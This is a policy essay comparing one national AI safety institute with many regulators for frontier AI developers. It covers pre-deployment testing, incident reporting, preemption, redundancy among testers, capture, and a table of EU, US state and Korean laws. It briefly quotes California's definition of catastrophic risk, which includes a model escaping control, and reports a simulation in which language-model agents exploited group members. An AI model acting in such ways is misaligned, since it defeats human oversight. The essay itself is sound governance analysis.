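# One national safety institute or many regulators: how frontier AI developers should be tested and overseen across jurisdictions

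## What a single national safety institute would replace

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since 2023 several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them, usually without any power to regulate. Some legislatures have also passed laws on what developers must publish and report. Because these bodies and laws developed separately, a company with a new model may face testing by American and British government scientists before release (pre-deployment testing), officials in Brussels who can investigate the model, and separate legal duties in California, New York and Illinois. People who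 want companies to deal mainly with one national body, rather than satisfy each country and state separately, usually have in mind the US institute, a small office in the Commerce Department.

The common complaint about the present arrangement is "fragmentation", which covers two problems. Lee Tiedrich, a technology lawyer and senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, describes both in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*. The first is that policymakers have responded to AI differently from country to country, and she wants their rules to be compatible enough for products to cross borders. The second is that state laws differ within the United States, which raises the cost and complexity of compliance and makes it harder for people to enforce their rights from one state to another.

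Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, but it cannot override European Union law. American companies can only comply with EU rules, negotiate or stay out of the market. A federal statute could therefore end the disagreement between California and the federal government without resolving the one between the United States and the EU.

Either kind of fragmentation can produce duplication, where two authorities ask for the same work, or conflict, where a company cannot obey two rules with one product or procedure. Duplication takes extra time and money, but conflict is worse because the company has to build two versions, leave one market or break one of the laws.

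### Four functions, and why they come apart

A public authority can do four things to a frontier developer, and a government could centralize any one of them without the rest:

1. Access for testing: outside examiners get to use the model, often before release.
2. Incident reporting: the company tells an authority when something has gone badly wrong.
3. The legal standard: a legislature or regulator fixes what the company must do.
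4. Enforcement: an authority investigates, orders corrections or imposes penalties.

A company can want one tester without wanting one regulator. Each extra tester gives more people access to an unreleased model, takes up more of the company's engineering time, and creates more copies of findings such as how to get the model to help with a weapon. These concerns don't affect how many authorities should receive incident reports or bring cases. A company that worries mainly about secrecy might accept a dozen regulators, provided they all asked for the same documents.

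OpenAI's position shows how far the functions can be separated. In July 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws and so create a national standard before Congress acts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would give the country one standard with several enforcers. OpenAI also wants a federal framework, but it shares unreleased models with both the British and American governments, so its practice so far is closer to one set of rules with two testers.

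Legislators separate the functions too. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, was one of the most centralizing texts of the year. It would have barred states for three years from making laws on how companies build models. Developers would still have reported serious incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

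### Who can compel and who can only ask

The US institute has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It continued testing but paid more attention to AI's commercial potential and supported a light-touch approach to regulation, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a presidential order of late September 2026 that required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". After that order, the institute became the Center for Advancing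 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a statutory center at NIST under another name.

Under all three of its names, the institute has only been able to request developers' cooperation, not require it. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that its scientists examine models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI before release. The institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements, guidelines and "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Congress has never formally authorized the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This helps explain how a cabinet secretary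 could rename and redirect it by announcement.

Other American bodies besides the US institute are involved in testing. A task force led by the institute had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and the federal government has run a separate classified benchmarking process since June. Even a developer that dealt only with the US government would have to deal with several offices, unless one of them represented the rest.

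Britain launched its institute in the same month as the American one, after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, with £100 million in funding. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before deployment. When Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, she writes, the UK institute was the only non-American body to get access to assess its safety. The institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and she writes that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

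The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a safety unit that does the work of an institute, but it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey from before the Paris summit of February 2025, found that the AI Office was the only institute then in existence with regulatory authority. The office can evaluate general-purpose models, investigate possible infringements and call on companies to take corrective action. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect in August 2026. The start of enforcement does not by itself settle the survey's doubt about whether the safety unit would have the people and money to test on the scale of its counterparts.

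Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network lets institutes compare methods and share research, but it has no authority over developers. According to Granados Hernández, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

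US state authorities, by contrast, act under statutes and can compel developers to comply. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report incidents. New York's law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. As Broadband Breakfast describes them, these laws rely on disclosure, reporting and private audits, and none sets up a state laboratory to test models.

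The two institutes with the longest record of testing frontier models can only ask developers for access. The American states that have the power to compel developers do not test models. The EU AI Office has the authority, on paper, to do both. To become a single authority in the full sense, the US institute would need powers it has never held.

### Four meanings of "deal with one institute"

A proposal that developers deal with one institute may be very small or very large. A small one would make the institute a voluntary main contact. NIST describes CAISI in these terms, as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. A developer then knows which federal office to talk to first, but it still owes California its reports and the EU its documentation. Other authorities keep all their powers, so none of them needs to agree to the arrangement.

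Under a second meaning, the authority in the developer's home country (the home authority) would do the testing, and other countries would accept its results in place of their own. Trade lawyers call this mutual recognition when it runs in both directions. The American and British institutes went part of the way in November 2024, when they jointly evaluated an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But both teams work on a joint test, whereas under mutual recognition one would rely on the other's report, which it must be able to read and have reason to trust. Granados Hernández observes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments, and it is hard to see how a foreign regulator could rely on findings it had no clearance to check.

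Under a deemed-compliance rule, a company that meets one regime's requirements also counts as meeting another's. The rule changes the legal standard but not the testing. If California's legislature declared that a risk plan good enough for the EU AI Act was good enough for California, a developer would write one plan instead of two. California's officials could keep their power to bring a case if the company ignored the plan, so the number of enforcers need not change. A legislature can adopt or repeal such a rule by itself, without a treaty.

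In the broadest sense, a single national institute would be an exclusive authority backed by preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Ceiling preemption bars states from demanding more than federal law does, while floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules. Only a ceiling makes the national authority exclusive, because under a floor developers still have to watch every state that might go further. The June draft leaned towards a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it put oversight in CAISI and left states free to regulate how people use AI systems, but not how companies build them. Preemption applies only within the US, so even an exclusive national authority would leave developers with as many regulators abroad as before.

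These four options differ in who has to consent. A main contact needs only the developer and the institute, mutual recognition needs foreign governments, deemed compliance needs the legislature that defers, and preemption needs Congress. An argument for one therefore doesn't necessarily support another. For example, the inconvenience of not knowing which federal office to call is a fair reason to name a main contact, but not to strike down a state law.

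### The main positions

The case for one national standard comes mostly from industry. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports how Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made that case at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. He wants a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, and he treats preemption as a means to it: "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" He fears that states will define AI products differently and that small firms will withdraw from states where compliance is hardest. His example of a true conflict is a set of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. The example is a good one, but it comes from online safety law and does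 not establish that state laws on frontier models conflict.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework built on the state laws, with CAISI as the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". The framework would also preempt state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator thezvi reads the proposal as an attempt to concentrate responsibility in CAISI and keep power from concentrating in the National Security Agency.

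Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also wants Congress to lead. He wants it to find the strongest protections that states have enacted and match them nationally. Ordinary conflict preemption would then apply, so a state rule would give way where it directly contradicted a federal one. This is close to floor preemption, which Trahan proposed in November for her later bill with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If two audit rules were designed differently, it might not be obvious which was more protective, and a developer would have to wait for a court to find out which one applied.

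Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and now a senator-elect, defends state experimentation. He told the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. A three-year freeze, he said, would stop them from responding as the technology changes, because "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. His own bill, however, includes much of what a federal law on catastrophic risk would contain. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it would require developers above the 10^26 line to publish safety plans and to report incidents to a Utah office. Fiefia says states have stepped in because Congress has not acted. On that view, the bill is partly a substitute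 for a federal statute. He withdrew it this year and plans to bring it back.

The EU also acts on the view that an authority is responsible for risks to the people in its territory, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The AI Act applies to models offered on the European market, so a model trained in San Francisco and tested by the American institute, CAISI, still falls under the AI Office. The Office can consider American test results, but Europeans decide how much weight to give them. According to NIST, one of CAISI's tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European official who accepted CAISI's findings would therefore be relying on a body whose duties can include opposing European rules.

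## What theory predicts about one authority and many

A European official who receives a test report from CAISI can accept it or order a second test. The sensible choice depends on what the second test would cost and how likely it is to find something the Americans missed. Most of the theory about one authority and many elaborates on this simple comparison.

### The cost of repeated work

Suppose a developer does two kinds of work for each regime. The common work, C, covers what every regime wants in some form, such as evaluations of dangerous capabilities and a plan for managing risks. The extra work, d, covers what only one regime wants: its forms, its meetings, its local lawyers. For n regimes the total cost is

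- C + nd, if the developer can reuse the common work;
- n(C + d), if it has to do the common work again each time.

With illustrative values of C = 10, d = 1 and n = 5, the developer would pay 55 without reuse, 15 with reuse and 11 under a single authority. Replacing five authorities that share nothing with one would save 44, but reuse alone would save 40 of that while keeping all five. If the developer could reuse half of the common work, it would pay 35.

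The cost argument therefore mainly supports reuse. It supports a single authority where reuse fails or the extra work is heavy. If d were 10, five authorities would cost 60 even with full reuse, compared with 20 for one.

Reuse can fail for practical reasons, for example because two authorities define an incident differently or because one cannot read the other's classified findings. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, calls the remedy regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. It describes firms that do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. The cost of that uncertainty also belongs in d.

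How much this matters depends on the size of the developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model, because only a few very rich companies train such models, and only once or twice a year. That seems plausible for money but less obviously true of time, since delaying a launch by a few weeks may hurt a developer more than the expense of compliance.

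Neither formula has a term for conflicting legal standards. If one country required developers to keep users' conversations for a year and another required them to delete the conversations after 30 days, neither sharing paperwork nor sending all testing to one institute would help, because the standards themselves would conflict.

### What a second tester catches

Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with a pilot who landed an airliner with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought public administrators were too quick to treat such spare capacity as waste. Drawing on John von Neumann, he argued that the chance of total failure shrinks geometrically as backups are added, a point quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022),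 a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Jonathan Bendor, who later studied redundancy in government, explains the point with brakes in a passage quoted on fs.blog. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

Testers of AI models would be much less reliable than brakes. If two independent testers each miss a given fault with probability 0.4, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so adding the second tester raises the chance of catching the fault from 60% to 84%.

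The benefit of adding testers depends largely on their misses being independent. If each tester misses a fault with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, two testers both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.4, two independent testers would both miss 16% of faults, but a correlation of 0.5 raises that to 28%, which halves the second tester's benefit. A correlation of that size would arise, for example, if a quarter of all faults were invisible to every tester and each tester independently missed one in five of the rest. A third tester would then reduce the joint miss rate only to about 26%, and a hundred testers could not get it below 25%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, gives the general rule that no amount of redundancy reduces the chance of failure below the chance of a failure that hits every component at once.

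Government testers may miss the same things for several reasons. They may use the same published benchmarks, hire from the same few laboratories and have access to the model only through the developer's interface. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a newer reason, which is that AI reviewers with a shared training heritage share blind spots, so they may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way. Two institutes that used similar models to grade test results would have this problem even if their human staff had no contact.

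Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), writing about engineering programmes, note that identical backup parts save the most on design but share any design error. The same goes for tests. If five authorities accept one test report, the developer's cost in the formula falls towards 15, but the five together catch no more than the one that did the testing. A sensible arrangement would reuse work that does not need a second opinion, such as the description of the model, and repeat work that does.

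*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore's paper on military planning, separates true redundancy from expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and overlapping missions. These labels are also useful for AI testing. Two institutes that run the same biology test are truly redundant. If they use different methods to test for the same danger, they are closer to a diversified portfolio, and a second institute would be most likely to find something new.

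In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) objected that earlier work took agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politician who employs them. An agency that expects another to catch a fault has less reason to look for it. If both testers in the example above slackened until each missed 63% of faults, together they would miss about 40%, the same share as one careful tester.

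Overlap can also arise without anyone intending it to improve reliability. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, traces duplicate federal programmes in the United States to congressional committees that have overlapping jurisdictions and protect their own. He finds that this duplication creates waste through more favours for interest groups, but also gives legislators better information. His preferred reform would encourage several committees to design programmes but discourage them from running several at once. Applied to AI, that would mean competing test designs but fewer competing test runs, which would save money but give up the chance for a second test to catch what the first missed.

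### Wrong objections and who can act on them

Adding testers can also make it more likely that a safe model is blocked. Suppose five authorities can each block a release, and each wrongly blocks a safe model 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks the model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If their errors coincide perfectly, the chance stays at 5%. Independence therefore helps a group of testers find faults, but it also leads to more safe models being blocked when each tester has a veto.

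By the same arithmetic, more testers make a leak more likely. If each tester had a 2% chance of leaking something dangerous about a model, the chance that at least one of five independent testers would do so would be nearly 10%.

But each country's authority blocks only its own market, so the 23% applies in full only to a developer that insists on releasing the same model everywhere on the same day. With five markets of equal size, wrong decisions close an average of 5% of the world market whether there is one authority or five. A single worldwide authority would wrongly close all five markets 5% of the time, while five separate authorities would often close one market and almost never close all of them.

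The results also depend on how many testers must object before a model is blocked. Suppose each of five testers wrongly objects to a safe model 5% of the time and catches a real fault 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and a block requires two objections, the group would wrongly block a safe model about 2% of the time and catch a real fault about 91% of the time, which is better on both counts than one tester alone. Governments are unlikely to submit to such a vote, but an official can wait for a second institute to confirm a finding before acting on it. The American and British institutes cannot block a model, so adding one of them to its testing provides another check without giving another body a veto.

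### Competition between authorities

Companies that can choose between authorities may favour the most convenient one, and authorities may compete to attract them. This could remove pointless rules, or it could remove protections. The EU AI Act requires member states to establish regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that differences between national sandboxes could lead companies to shop around and could undermine a uniform reading of the Act, even though the same text applies in every member state. She recommends firmer guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, which brings the member states together, but does not ask for a single central sandbox.

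Frontier developers cannot escape a law like the AI Act by moving their headquarters, which weakens their threat to move. But moving could let them escape a duty that depends on where they are based. If foreign governments accepted the home authority's tests, a developer could in principle choose its home country to get the tester it preferred. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists mutual recognition among the remedies for regulatory havens, along with internationally agreed baseline standards and links to export controls. The baseline standards would need to come first, because mutual recognition without them would make a haven more attractive.

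Nations also compete by loosening rules to keep their companies ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries do not have to choose between security and regulation, and that giving up safeguards does not win the race. It does not endorse a particular regulatory structure, so it does not favor either a single authority or many.

A low common standard could reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which companies along a chain of development invest in both performance and safety, and a regulator sets a minimum standard. With quadratic costs, a weak minimum can leave safety lower than no regulation would, while some stronger minimums leave both companies better off because each can count on the other to keep its commitment. Under ceiling preemption, then, a weak federal rule that displaced stronger state rules might be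 worse than no rule at all. But the game has only one regulator, so it cannot show that many would do better. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which uses language models as players in a game about regulation, leaves competition between agencies to future work. The idea of a race between AI regulators still rests largely on analogy.

### Capture, and the authority as the threat

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because the industry lobbies it and hires its staff. A single agency gives lobbyists a single target. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed veto points make the whole system harder to manipulate.

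If each agency has an illustrative 20% chance of capture, a system with one agency fails 20% of the time. With five independent agencies, the chance that all are captured is about 3 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is captured is 67%. The first figure matters more if each agency makes its own decision, since capturing one leaves four honest ones. The second matters more under mutual recognition, because a company needs to capture only one agency whose reports the rest accept.

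*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also acknowledges that the regulator itself may be the threat. It counts this danger, which proposals for central coordination seldom address, as a limitation of its own scheme. The worry is plausible in the United States, where a cabinet secretary could redirect the institute by announcement. Two other theoretical works reach similar conclusions, though they assert them more than prove them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that over-centralisation creates single points of failure, and crises of legitimacy when the central authority errs. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), on AI in finance, recommends independent auditors and several layers of regulation because a single layer amplifies weaknesses that firms already share.

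Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, offer an actual mechanism. In their model, people can join a group run by a self-interested centre. In the simplest version the group has a fixed cost κ, which its m members share equally, so everyone's bill falls as the group grows. When a member leaves, the centre's own share rises by κ/(m − 1) − κ/m, which equals κ/(m(m − 1)). With κ = 10, a departure costs the centre 5 in a group of two, 0.5 in a group of five and 0.11 in a group of ten. The larger the group, the less the centre fears losing anybody. It has reason to treat each member fairly only if

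αδᴸ × κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ g(1 − δᴸ).

Here g is what the centre gains per round by exploiting one member, α is the chance that the victim notices and leaves, L is the number of rounds before anyone may leave, and δ is the chance that the game continues after each round. With κ = 10, g = 1, α = 0.5 and δᴸ = 0.9, the threat of exit can keep the centre honest in groups of up to seven members, so 30 people would need at least five centres. A larger group can exist only if something else, such as audits or legal penalties, restrains the centre.

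The three researchers also ran ten simulations with 30 agents, each driven by a language model. Several centres formed repeatedly but did not stabilise. Power concentrated, centres exploited their members, members left, and new groups appeared. It is unclear how closely such agents resemble governments, so the algebra is more useful than the simulations.

For safety institutes, the result depends on who can leave. Governments that relied on American testing could withdraw, but losing one small country would barely affect the US institute. Losing the EU would matter more, a difference the model leaves out because it treats all members as equal. Developers can also leave, because they provide access voluntarily, and there are only about five of them. On this logic, the institute has much stronger reasons to keep each developer content than to satisfy a small foreign government, so the threat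 of exit does constrain it, but in favour of the companies it tests.

There is an older democratic argument for one authority. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts Herman Finer's 1941 view that ministerial responsibility needs clear lines of command. With five authorities, each can blame the other four for a missed fault. A single body can't, which is an advantage if voters or legislators can dismiss the people in charge. This advantage does not extend to people who have no vote in the country where the authority sits.

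### Learning from different rules

Landau's second reason for duplication was that any plan put into effect is an experiment, and nobody can tell whether it was a mistake without an alternative to compare it with. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his conclusion that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected." *From Firms to Computation* makes a related claim about AI, that overlapping jurisdictions find locally effective rules sooner.

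Trying different rules in different places shows which rules work only if the results can differ between those places. A state that regulates chatbots for children can compare its complaints or injuries with its neighbour's. For catastrophic risk, little or no such comparison is possible, because the same few models are on sale everywhere, a serious disaster would cross borders, and there have been too few such events to compare. If a New York rule prevented a catastrophe, it would prevent it in Ohio as well, so comparing the two states would not reveal the rule's effect. This supports part of Fiefia's division of labour between the states and the federal government.

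Governments can still compare intermediate results, such as how many faults each institute found, how soon incident reports arrived and what each procedure cost. To learn from experiments with different methods, they need to measure these results in the same way and publish them. A single agency could get some of the same benefit by having two teams use different methods.

### When the strictest rule spreads

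Different rules may not stay different. A company that has to build a compliant product for a large, strict market may find it cheaper to sell that product everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, built on her work and gave five conditions that make it more likely:

- the market is large and multinational companies serve it;
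- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce workable rules;
- demand does not fall much when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality;
- keeping two versions of the product is expensive.

They call this change in products a de facto effect. A de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the law because they admire it, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, because their companies already comply, or because the EU attaches conditions to trade. The two researchers thought both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act, which was then a proposal. They expected the clearest de facto effect in some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices, and thought one was possible for foundation models, the large general systems on which other products run. They also foresaw that legislators might add duties for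 such models, as the EU later did.

For frontier models, the fifth condition probably decides whether a rule spreads, and the result depends on the duty the rule imposes. A rule that changed how a developer trains a model would spread easily, since nobody wants to pay for two training runs. A duty to write a report for Brussels need not change anything in Texas. A developer can also keep a feature out of Europe for some months without training a second model.

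Where the effect is strong, companies in practice follow the strictest law everywhere. They therefore face less fragmentation than a count of laws suggests, which weakens the argument for a single authority. The argument for many regulators is weaker too, because the variety that was supposed to produce learning disappears. People outside Europe live under a standard they had no part in making, and if the strictest rule is a bad one, the mistake spreads with it. Federal preemption would not change any of this where the strictest rule is European. The effect also cannot resolve a true conflict between two laws, because no version of a product satisfies both.

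### Lessons from trade, climate and arms control

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one global body for AI with the existing scatter of UN agencies, standards bodies and treaties, looking for evidence in the history of international institutions. A national institute is central only inside its own country, so each of the paper's six considerations needs some adapting to apply to one.

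Two considerations favour centralisation. The first is political power. The World Trade Organization made equal treatment of its members a basic rule of trade, and drafters of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental agreements had no comparable central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the contradiction. The second is efficiency and participation. Hundreds of environmental agreements required more travel, reporting and secretariats, which put poorer states at a disadvantage. In AI, every separate body also has to hire scarce machine-learning experts, and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting. Large companies can, which is a serious problem for the claim that having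 many authorities makes oversight more accountable to the public.

Slowness and brittleness count against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, whereas the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38%. That comparison reflects the number of negotiators, so it applies less well to a national institute, which one government can create quickly. The argument about brittleness applies better. Critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. A central body is an easier target for lobbyists, though powerful actors can also dominate a scattered system by taking part in every forum. A scattered system would fail as completely only if all its parts broke at once. As with Landau's argument, this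 protection is weaker if the parts share a flaw.

The other drawback is a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, while a smaller US-led partnership won non-binding commitments from countries outside the Kyoto Protocol. Safety institutes would face this trade-off in mutual recognition, because a common test might become less demanding as more governments had to agree on it.

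Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping and coordination favour one authority or many. Forum shopping let rich countries move intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. It also let campaigners against landmines leave a stalled forum and obtain the Ottawa Treaty. Coordination can come from a central body or develop out of separate agreements. The 1947 trade agreement and many smaller treaties coalesced into the WTO, but that took decades.

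They conclude that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better attempts. For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. The advice is sensible, but it rests on historical examples, and nobody has counted how often central and scattered regimes succeed. They also concede that the WTO's strength may simply reflect American support, and they wrote before any safety institute existed.

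### Facts that would favour each side

A second test is worth its cost when

(fall in the joint miss rate) × (share of models with a serious fault) × (harm from a missed fault) > C + d.

If one model in 20 has such a fault and the other figures are unchanged, the harm has to exceed about 92 times the cost of the common work with independent testers, and about 183 times with a correlation of 0.5. The harm from help with a biological weapon would easily exceed both thresholds, while most ordinary product defects would fall below them. The formula ignores false alarms and assumes that the developer fixes what the testers find, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher.

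A single tester would be easier to justify if institutes kept finding the same faults, or if their wrong objections often delayed safe models. There would be a stronger case for a single legal standard if laws contradicted each other, or if authorities repeatedly refused developers' requests to accept common documents. High local costs would also favour one authority, because reuse does not remove them.

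The case for several testers would be stronger if a second institute regularly found serious faults that the first had missed, especially if it used different methods. The case for several independent authorities would also be stronger if there were signs that politicians or companies had distorted one institute's findings, or proof that developers could send the same documents to every authority at little extra cost.

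A shortage of skilled evaluators could override much of this. If a second institute could hire only from the first, both might get worse at testing. If each then missed more than 63% of faults, the two together would catch fewer than the first did alone before it lost staff.

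## How far the laws on frontier AI actually differ

Having several authorities adds little work for a developer if it can send the same material to all of them. Whether it can depends on the wording of the laws. Three American states have passed frontier-safety laws that share most of their text, while the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. South Korea has a less demanding law, China regulates something rather different, and Britain has no frontier-safety statute.

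### What each law requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this means risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the European market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

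According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has a Safety and Security chapter for the few companies with systemic-risk models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

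California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they handle ten matters, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the risks of using their own models internally. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

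California lets each company set its own thresholds instead of specifying how safe a model has to be, and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework. The same is true in New York and Illinois, so all three states can enforce the same company's framework without agreeing on what a good framework would contain.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced most of it with language close to California's. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, still call some provisions a marked departure from California, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and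 lets the new state office write further rules, but it has no section protecting whistleblowers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual outside audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must judge whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer could pass the audit with a model that a government tester would consider dangerous.

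Smaller frontier developers have some duties in all three states, such as reporting incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for managing incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

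China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Much of this concerns the content the service produces for users, so a framework written for California would be of little use for a Chinese filing, although the leading American developers do not offer their models to the public in mainland China.

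The United Kingdom relies only on voluntary testing by its institute. According to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, the government announced in July 2024 that it intended to regulate advanced AI, but it has not introduced a bill.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
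| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10^26; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500m | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California | Systems of at least 10^26 that meet further criteria |
| Published safety framework | Code: full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
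| Risk assessment | Yes, reported to the AI Office | Yes, under the developer's framework | Yes, under the developer's framework | Yes, under the developer's framework | Yes, results to the ministry |
| Outside audit | No compliance audit; Code asks for outside model evaluation, with exceptions | No | No | Every year | No |
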